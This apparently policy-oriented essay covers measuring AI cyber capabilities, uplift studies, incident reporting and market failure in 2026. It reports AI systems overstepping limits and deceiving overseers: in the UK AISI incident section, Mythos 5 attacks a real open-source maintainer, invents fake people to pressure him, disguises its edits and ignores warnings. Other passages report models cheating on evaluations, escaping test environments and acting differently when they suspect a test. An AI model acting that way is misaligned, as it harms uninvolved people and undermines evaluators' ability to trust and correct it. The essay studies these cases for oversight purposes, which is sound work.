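CAISI uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28 points. This 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

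A single score is a convenient summary of a model's ability, but it can hide differences between skills. A model that is poor at mathematics and excellent at hacking would get a middling score, which would understate its hacking ability. CAISI addressed this problem in its July report on GLM-5.2 by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

That report relied partly on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a version of the software that Chrome uses to run web-page code. This version has a known flaw, and the model also receives the patch that fixes it. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the score is the share of possible milestones that the model reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

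Two weeks later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The set-ups may have differed, although chance could explain much of the gap. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32%. It never reached the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

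GLM-5.3 followed in August, and several organisations found a large improvement. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to the 日本時事新聞 article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in its assessment of 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quoted that judgement in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* and added that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Their finding about capability already has support from elsewhere, but the figure on safeguards would benefit from independent replication because the researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

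Progress on the British ranges was faster still. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By late July, four publicly released closed models had done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

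All of these range results come from conditions that favour the attacker. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the networks. On The Last Ones, setting off alarms carries no penalty. The range's designers also built in a route for the attack, which a real network might not have.

### Three successes in ten runs

Suppose a model completes an attack in three of ten runs. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but ten runs are too few to be confident in that number. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

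(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Over many uses of the method, roughly 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided the runs were independent and the set-up stayed the same.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
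|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones is compatible with a true success rate of 40%, and six successes are compatible with a rate of 31%. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker, since Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5.

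Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards before release if a model completes the attack in at least half of its attempts. The model with three successes appears to fall below that threshold, but its true rate could be 60%. Officials have to decide whether to restrict a model only when the whole interval is above the threshold, or to clear it only when the whole interval is below. A licensing body would probably prefer the second, more cautious approach, while an evaluator with no veto would in effect be using the first.

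The cautious version can be impossible to satisfy if the test is too small. With a threshold of 20%, a model that failed all ten runs would still not satisfy it, because the interval extends to 28%. The model would need 16 failures in a row, or 73 if the threshold were 5%. At $85 a run, 73 runs cost about $6,200, which is trivial for a developer and affordable even for CAISI. A legislature that wants a numerical threshold should therefore also specify the number of runs, and at this price it has little reason to specify only ten.

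The threshold should also include the number of attempts an attacker gets. A model with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Across the interval, that chance could range from 43% to 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a failed attack may alert the victim, but many attackers can move on to another victim.

A hundred runs on The Last Ones would give a good estimate of how often a model defeats it, but officials want to know about networks in general. More runs on the same network do not reduce that uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, which announces NIST AI 800-3, draws this distinction for benchmarks. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the particular questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the estimate also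 depends on which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence does not show which has the higher generalized accuracy.

NIST's statisticians propose analyzing benchmark results with a generalized linear mixed model. The method resembles item response theory, but treats each question's difficulty as a draw from a larger pool, which lets the evaluator estimate performance on questions that are not in the test. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

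The method can also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of table-reading problems and a set of logical-fallacy problems. On the table problems, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the fallacy problems, their results on the same question varied more between attempts. In a cyber test, the first pattern would mean that some networks are nearly always vulnerable and others are fairly safe, while the second would mean that an attacker who keeps trying will probably get into any network. The two patterns call for different precautions, but an average would not distinguish them. No statistical model can make up for having only one or two networks, so UK AISI would learn more from building additional ranges than from better analysis of the current ones.

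### Measuring what people can do with a model

Testing a model on its own can't show how much it helps a person. A novice may misunderstand correct instructions or lack the manual skill to carry them out. An uplift study measures the help directly by comparing how well one group does a task with the AI system and another does it with some alternative, such as an internet search. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so that differences in talent even out.

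This design is familiar from medical trials, but governments have not settled how to apply it to AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November that the US evaluator was seeking comments on a draft guide, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. Comments on NIST's much earlier draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, closed in March 2026, and even there NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

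*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how an uplift study can work. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

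METR presents this as a pilot of the method, and a single programming task is weak evidence about other work. The choice of baseline is still useful for policy, because a regulator deciding about a new model wants to know what it adds to the models people already have, which is the idea behind marginal risk. A comparison with no AI would also count what existing models can already do, and would make almost any new model look alarming.

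Uplift studies have serious practical problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run them and found difficulties at every stage of a study. The remedies they documented include shared libraries of tasks and version control for the systems under test, so that researchers know exactly which model each participant used. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon, so they substitute a harmless task and hope that skill at it carries over to the real one.

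The number of participants is another limit. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with an internet search and 20% can with a model. A trial would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If the model raised the rate to 40%, about 30 would be enough. A small trial that finds no significant uplift therefore rules out only a very large effect, and it could easily miss a doubling of the number of people who can do something dangerous. By the time a large trial is complete, the developer may have released a better model.

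### Models that cheat or suspect a test

Higher scores do not always reflect greater skill. A model that has to break into a practice system may find a published solution online, or find the answer in a file its testers forgot to hide. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported this kind of problem in tests by the security company Irregular. NIST has also published a post on the subject by its evaluator, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

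Testers can read the records of each run, throw out answers the model got by cheating, and keep the grading material where the model can't access it. Cutting off the internet is the simplest precaution, but it removes a tool that any real attacker would have, so the test may underestimate the model's abilities instead of overestimating them. Some cheating is also informative. If a model breaks out of its test environment to find the answer, its score doesn't measure its ability at the original task, but the evaluators have learned that it can and will break out, which may be more important.

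A model could behave better than usual or hide an ability if it detects signs that it is being tested. Models sometimes write, while working through a task, that it may be a test. Such changes in behavior matter most for propensity tests, which are useful only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use.

A test can still be useful when the model remarks that it might be being tested. Considering that possibility is weaker than believing it, and the model may still act as it otherwise would. The test's value depends largely on how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it suspects a test nearly everywhere, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but if it suspects one only when it is being tested, good results in propensity tests are very weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Evaluators can investigate this by building tests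 out of real tasks and comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

A model's ability to recognize likely tests does less damage to tests of capability. If a model completes a 32-step attack, it is capable of doing so whether or not it recognized the test. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have underperformed because it recognized the test. This is another reason to treat a low score as a minimum estimate of capability. It also weakens any rule, including a licensing rule, that lets a developer release a model because the model failed a dangerous task.

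### From a capability to a harm

Even a perfect capability test would not measure harm. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has got into the network, so a real attacker would first have to get in. That attacker must also want to cause damage, obtain a model without effective safeguards, avoid notice and do something the victim cannot quickly reverse. Safeguards can depend heavily on how a request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an attack in a sample of ten ExploitBench tasks, whose wording did not suggest a crime. Its weights are also public, so a user can remove the refusals altogether.

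The difference between a capability and a harm is even larger in CAISI's biology test. CAISI measured how often models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models. The test is a reasonable way to evaluate safeguards, but a model that gave long, useless answers would do worse than one that gave short, accurate ones.

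The same skills also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the software's owners fix them before attackers get a comparable model, a higher score on a hacking test could coincide with fewer successful attacks. UK AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months, which suggests how long the owners have.

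AI systems can also cause harm that the tests do not detect. A test range for attacks on company networks does not measure whether a model writes convincing fraudulent emails, and a criminal may be very successful using a model that never gets past step 11 of the test.

Capability tests are therefore better at ruling harm out than at predicting it. If a model fails badly with its safeguards off, plenty of time and no defenders, and evaluators have good reason to think it performed as well as it could, it probably won't carry out that kind of attack by itself in the real world. If it succeeds, officials know only that lack of skill is no longer an obstacle. UK AISI could make its tests more realistic by adding defenders and alarms to its cyber ranges. Officials can also look at how people have used older models. When GLM-5.2 came out, people had been using Opus 4.6, which has similar cyber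 skills, for four months. Their use of it, allowing for Anthropic's safeguards, is at least as relevant to the danger as another test score.

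## Tracking harm after release

People's experience with older models is useful evidence about newer ones, but only if somebody records it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which CAISI published in March 2026, surveys how well that works. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It reports wide agreement that somebody should monitor AI systems in use, but few settled methods for doing it.

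Ordinary use of an AI model is much more varied than the controlled tests done before release. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses will probably not show up in a few hundred trials, but it will appear about ten times a day in a product with a million daily uses. Faults may also come from combining the model with other parts of a product, such as a customer database, a search tool or another company's filter.

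Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. A firm has good commercial reasons to watch the first two, but much less reason to look for harm to people who are not its customers. To get that information, a government has to define an incident, decide who must report one, find out how much people use each system, investigate the serious cases and publish the results.

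### Incidents and near misses

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a definition of an AI *incident* that others can adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes it as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

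A near miss is an event in which something went wrong but luck or a safeguard prevented harm. "Hazard" is a broader term that also covers standing conditions, such as a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both events that caused harm and events that could have.

In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, added another definition. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they cause harm. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the OECD would count that as an incident, but it isn't a control incident because someone told the model to do it. An agent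 that breaks its operator's rules and achieves nothing has caused a control incident, though probably only a hazard under the OECD's definition. Totals under the two definitions therefore cover largely different events.

It would be sensible to record both harms and near misses, with the outcome and the cause in separate fields. Near misses are worth recording because they are usually more common than disasters and often have the same causes. For the severe and irreversible harms that most worry supporters of licensing, near misses may provide the only real-world data available before such a harm occurs.

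### Who reports, and to whom

No single party has all the information about an incident. The victim knows about the injury but perhaps not that an AI system was involved. The company that deployed the system knows what its product did. The developer may not know how a customer uses its model unless the customer tells it, and Rao and colleagues list legal obstacles to sharing that information. Activity logs can contain personal data, and firms have promised confidentiality to their business customers. One workshop participant did not know where to report odd behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. A later NIST workshop on the subject drew more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

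*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. That seems right, since a duty on developers and large deployers would cover serious events that they detect, and the public could report injuries that companies never hear about. The federal key practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary. Some US states already have laws that require reporting.

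If a company must report the harms it finds and expects to be punished for each one, it has a reason not to look very hard.

US aviation has a partial solution to people's reluctance to report near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report them to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. For AI, too, the body that collects near misses should be separate from the body that punishes them. An evaluator without a veto has an advantage here over a licensing agency, because a developer with a pending licence application would be reluctant to tell the agency about a near miss.

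The comparison is limited because aviation reports come from thousands of individuals, whereas outsiders could often guess which of a handful of AI companies had filed an anonymous report. There is also little case for sparing a company the consequences of serious harm. The protection would probably help individual engineers most, since they may know of a near miss their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

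### What the public databases can show

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms from deployed systems, and people review each case before adding it. The OECD finds cases for its AI Incidents Monitor automatically, from news outlets it considers reputable, and plans to add submissions from the public. The AI Vulnerability Database catalogues weaknesses in systems rather than events. It held about 40 of them, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

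These collections can show that a type of harm exists and how it comes about, since one well-documented case is enough for that. They are poor guides to how common a harm is. Each database applies its own criteria, and participants in CAISI's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Journalists report a new kind of fraud when it first appears but not once it is common, so the number of recorded incidents can level off while the harm grows.

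The OECD's reporting framework would make entries more consistent. Perset and colleagues started with 88 candidate fields from four existing sources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the system's connection to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version, the date, the developer's name and the breadth of deployment are optional. An official could therefore receive a complete report and still be unable to tell which product was involved. Leaving these fields optional is understandable on a form that anyone may fill in, since a victim may not know which model was behind a chatbot. But national authorities may make more fields mandatory, and they should at least require developers and deployers to give all of these details.

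Even a full list of incidents would not show which system is more dangerous without data on how much each one is used. Suppose one system has 60 reported incidents in 300 million uses and another has 15 in 15 million. The first has four times as many reports, but its rate is 0.2 per million uses, compared with 1 per million for the second.

A rate of harm can mislead if its denominator is poorly chosen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models got into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The company eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, which gives one incident per 120 million. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it thought the model could have reached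 the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. The second rate is far more informative, because a model without internet access cannot break into outside systems. For AI agents, a useful denominator would count the hours or tasks in which the agent could have caused the harm being measured. Companies may regard such figures as commercially sensitive, but an evaluator could receive them in confidence and publish only the rates.

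In medicine, reports of harm can prompt a study even when they can't be used to calculate a reliable rate. In 1999 US officials received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in infants who had recently had a new rotavirus vaccine. Trials before approval had been too small to show whether the vaccine could cause the condition, and the reports couldn't show this either, because some infants develop it without the vaccine. Officials recommended suspending the vaccine and compared infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not. The comparison confirmed a link, and later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999.

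The reports were valuable because officials treated them as a reason to investigate rather than as a measurement. An AI evaluator could work the same way. If several people reported that a customer-service agent had leaked personal data, the evaluator could ask the companies using it for a random sample of sessions and compare them with sessions that human staff handled.

### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

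One of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened while UK AISI was testing models with some safeguards switched off, so it was not strictly harm after release. But it affected people who had nothing to do with the test, and the investigation is a good public example of how to look for a cause.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge on two simulated networks. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

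In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target may later install. It proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, then created fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the model, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

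The behaviour began on 25 July, but UK AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They had no monitoring designed for the test itself, so an agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer.

A database could record all this as one, ten or 19 incidents, depending on whether it counts events, runs or actions. The rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts it at nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The figure also does not apply to ordinary use.

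The agents may have misbehaved because the task was impossible. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That may have contributed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Another possible explanation was an honest mistake, since Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident. On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They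 then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to generate the internet's replies so that nothing could leave the laboratory. Separately, they asked the model what it thought about the attack.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that had all 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. An honest mistake therefore cannot fully explain why it continued.

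Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as an explanation, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. In 90% of its answers it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although many human programmers use that assistant. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. This suggests motivated reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer really was human and invalid arguments for that true conclusion would be harder to spot. Carelessness may also explain part of the behaviour, since every model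 that attacked did so in many runs without considering possible harm.

The replay has two other limits. It starts when the attack is already under way, so it is better evidence of why the model persisted than of why it began. The investigators also replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones in every version. The experiment therefore shows that the attack could continue without those words, but not how much they had contributed to it.

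To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the investigators built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or fewer. The problem clearly extends beyond one model or company, but whether it is shrinking is less clear. Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, and the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion.

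Outsiders could learn a great deal from the design of the replay, the results for each model and the list of bad arguments, all of which UK AISI published. It withheld the maintainer's identity, and only a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts. Both organisations had a stake in the findings, since UK AISI had left the internet connection open and Anthropic had built the model. UK AISI was right to give METR the transcripts for an independent review, even though it had been fairly frank about its own errors.

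Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped the model complete its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They could not check this because they had no information about the training process. An evaluator with access to transcripts but not training records can often establish what a model did and rule out some explanations without finding the cause.

### Estimating what nobody reported

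Most incidents will never get this much attention, and many will not appear on any list. If two lists cover the same period and use the same definition, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. The first list contains 24 of the second list's 80 incidents, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list should also contain about 30% of the total, which makes the total

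120 × 80 / 24 = 400.

Together the lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, so about 224 are on neither. With an overlap of only 24, chance alone makes this estimate quite imprecise, and the data would be compatible with a total anywhere from roughly 280 to 500.

More seriously, the calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. AI incident databases mostly violate this assumption because they rely on the same news. If there were really 800 incidents and newspapers covered 400 of them, two lists drawn independently from the newspapers could still have 120 and 80 entries with 24 in common. The formula would still give 400, but that would be the number of incidents in the news, and the two lists would have missed 624 incidents instead of 224. The problem is worse when one database copies from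 another. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, so the overlap between them can't be used to estimate how many incidents both have missed.

Lists that specialise in different harms cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one concentrated on physical injuries and the other on cyberattacks, they might share only eight incidents, and the formula would give 1,200 even if the true total were 400. Differences in how the lists record incidents have the same effect, for example if one records the UK AISI case as one entry, the other records it as several, and nobody matches them.

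An evaluator could improve the estimate by comparing incident records gathered in different ways, such as company reports, insurance claims and public complaints. With three or more sources, it could also estimate some of the dependence between them. An estimate based on news databases is best treated as a minimum, because databases that share sources usually make it too low.

### When the number of reports rises

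The number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of harmful incidents people report. Suppose reports rise from 100 to 180 in a year. If the share of incidents that people report has grown from 20% to 30%, the true number of incidents has risen from 500 to 600. If use has also grown by half, harm per use has fallen by a fifth, but a legislator who saw only the reports would conclude that AI had become 80% more dangerous.

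Better searching has already produced a rise of this kind. Anthropic's first search found three incidents but missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The total rose by a third, although no new incident had occurred. UK AISI also searched for older cases and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

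To tell these explanations apart, officials need usage figures and the dates of each incident and its report. If many new reports concern old events, people are probably searching harder. Deaths and large financial losses are difficult to hide, so if they stay level relative to use while minor incidents and near misses rise sharply, better reporting is the more likely cause. A jump in reports just after a new reporting duty takes effect, or one that comes mostly from a single company, also suggests better reporting.

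The most reliable check would be a regular audit that does not depend on anyone's decision to report. Each quarter, an evaluator could search the same number of randomly chosen agent sessions for harm, using the same method and standard. If reports doubled but the audit found harm at the same rate, the increase would come from people reporting a larger share of the harm or from wider use of agents. The audit would have to be large to catch rare events, and companies would have to give the evaluator access to customers' data in a form that protected privacy.

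## Diagnosing a market failure

To diagnose a market failure, officials have to compare the care a firm takes with the care that would be worth its cost. Even a reliable count of harm would not show that a market had failed. Cars injure people although makers and drivers take many precautions, and preventing every injury would cost more than almost anyone would want to pay. A market can also fail before anyone gets hurt, if a developer skips a precaution that was worth taking and gets lucky.

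### How much care a firm will pay for

A firm that looks only at its own costs chooses the level of care that minimises

C + s × p × H.

C is the cost of the care, p is the probability of a harm, H is its size, and s is the share of the harm that the firm bears, for example through compensation or lost customers. More care raises C and lowers p. Society bears the whole harm, so for society the best level of care minimises

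C + p × H.

Suppose a test costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls by $100 million, so society comes out $70 million ahead. A firm that bears 10% of the harm would gain only $10 million from the test, so it declines to run it. It would run the test if it bore at least 30%, because its gain would then cover the cost. A reform that raised its share to 25% would not change its decision.

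If the firm declines to run the test, there is still a 98% chance that no disaster occurs. The market has failed either way, because the test was worth running given what people knew at the time. If the firm runs the test, a 1% chance of disaster remains. A disaster in that case would not show a market failure unless some further precaution was also worth its cost.

A firm that bore 40% of the harm would run the test, even though other people would bear the other 60%. Economists call such a spillover inframarginal, meaning that making the firm bear more of the harm would not change what it does. Dourado, in *Is there a cybersecurity market failure?*, used the idea to argue that an externality is not always a market failure. People who protect their own computers also protect strangers, and a blog post on the paper, *Inducing failure* (2012), explains that most people already have enough reason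 to do so for their own sake. Dourado concluded that the alleged failures in cybersecurity are much smaller than they first appear. The argument is strongest where the person taking care has a lot to lose, and weaker for a developer whose model helps a criminal attack someone else's network.

The diagnosis depends on more than s, the share of the harm that the firm bears. If the test reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points instead of one, it would prevent $20 million of expected harm at a cost of $30 million, and the firm would be right to refuse even if it bore all of the harm. A firm might also refuse because it thinks the danger is smaller than officials do, and making it bear more of the harm may not settle that disagreement about the evidence.

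### Harm to people outside the sale

Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations and how can we improve them* lists four ways markets fail: excess market power, negative externalities, information asymmetries and the overuse of shared resources. For AI, it also helps to look separately at public goods, races between developers, and firms that could not pay for the harm they cause. These types overlap, since races and an inability to pay are often why an externality leads firms to take too little care.

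An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) uses a simple model to show why a developer may neglect such costs. Someone who values a tool at $100 and expects it to cause them $30 of harm will pay no more than $70, so the developer has a reason to make it safer. If the $30 of harm falls on strangers instead, the buyer will still pay $100.

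One sign of this problem would be that a developer quickly fixes faults its customers complain about but is slow to fix equally serious faults that hurt other people. The July incident at UK AISI affected people outside the test, but it does not show that Anthropic took too little care, because that would require evidence of what a better precaution would have cost.

Some apparent externalities are only changes in price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. When a new buyer bids up a price, existing buyers lose and sellers gain, as when newcomers to a town push up rents. This isn't a market failure in itself, though it may be unfair. The case for a market failure is stronger if a utility builds capacity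 for data centres that then use less than expected, and recovers the cost from residents. Ohio has addressed that problem by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years.

### What buyers cannot see

An information asymmetry can discourage safety even if all the harm falls on the buyer. Suppose careful testing adds $5 to a product's cost, and buyers would pay $20 more for a product they knew was safer. If they cannot tell which product is safer, a seller that tests carefully cannot charge more, and a rival that doesn't can undercut it.

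The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a study showing how a buyer could miss such a difference. Researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A buyer who relied on benchmarks would have had no reason to pay more for the reliable version.

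Officials could look for large differences in independent safety test results that have no effect on prices or sales. But buyers may know about the differences and not care much, perhaps because they use the product for low-stakes work. They may also have learned enough from a trial period. Secrecy alone is also weak evidence of a market failure, since developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as protecting intellectual property or model security.

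Bengio and colleagues treat information asymmetries separately from market failures, mainly because they are concerned with what researchers and policymakers do not know. The distinction is useful because a developer might show its test results to a large customer under a confidentiality agreement but not to the government. The government would then struggle to regulate, even though the customer's decision to buy was informed by the results.

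People can also misjudge a product when the information is available. Guerreiro and colleagues call the resulting harm an "internality". Their example is a system that manipulates its users into choices that make them worse off. If users overlook this harm when they decide whether to buy, they won't pay more for a less harmful system, so the developer loses that reason to reduce the harm.

### Safety research that rivals can use

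A public good is something many people can use at once, and its supplier cannot easily keep it from people who have not paid. A published method for testing models fits this description fairly well. Suppose the method would cost $20 million to develop and would be worth $8 million to each of five developers. Its total value to them would be $40 million, but none of them would pay for it alone.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, explain that markets tend to supply too little research because early inventors do not collect the profit from the later breakthroughs they make possible. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a related problem in the AI supply chain, where one company provides a language model to several competing businesses. The provider's safety training benefits all of them, but the provider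 recovers only part of the gain through negotiated fees, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's model covers everyday accidents such as toxic answers but excludes catastrophic risk.

If testing methods are a public good, most of the widely shared tests should come from governments, universities and non-profits. Some important cyber tests from 2026 fit this pattern, since UK AISI built The Last Ones and Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench. But this may only show that such institutions built these tests before companies did. A shortage of published tests is also weak evidence of a market failure, because testers may keep tests private so that they don't end up in training data.

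*Is Cybersecurity a Public Good* points out that private firms would not spend so much on security if it were purely a public good, so they must get a substantial private return. The same is true of some AI safety research, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. The return is probably much smaller for research into dangers that customers do not notice, such as a model that behaves well only during tests. Officials should therefore diagnose market failures topic by topic, not for safety research as a whole.

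### Races between developers

Suppose two developers could each spend three more months on testing. If both do, each earns $100 million. If only one does, it earns $40 million and its rival earns $130 million. If neither does, accidents put off some customers and each earns $70 million. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $70 million each instead of $100 million. Friedman's *Market Failure* defines market failure in general as a situation in which each person's rational choice leads to a worse result than if everyone had done something else. Harm to outsiders would make the result worse still.

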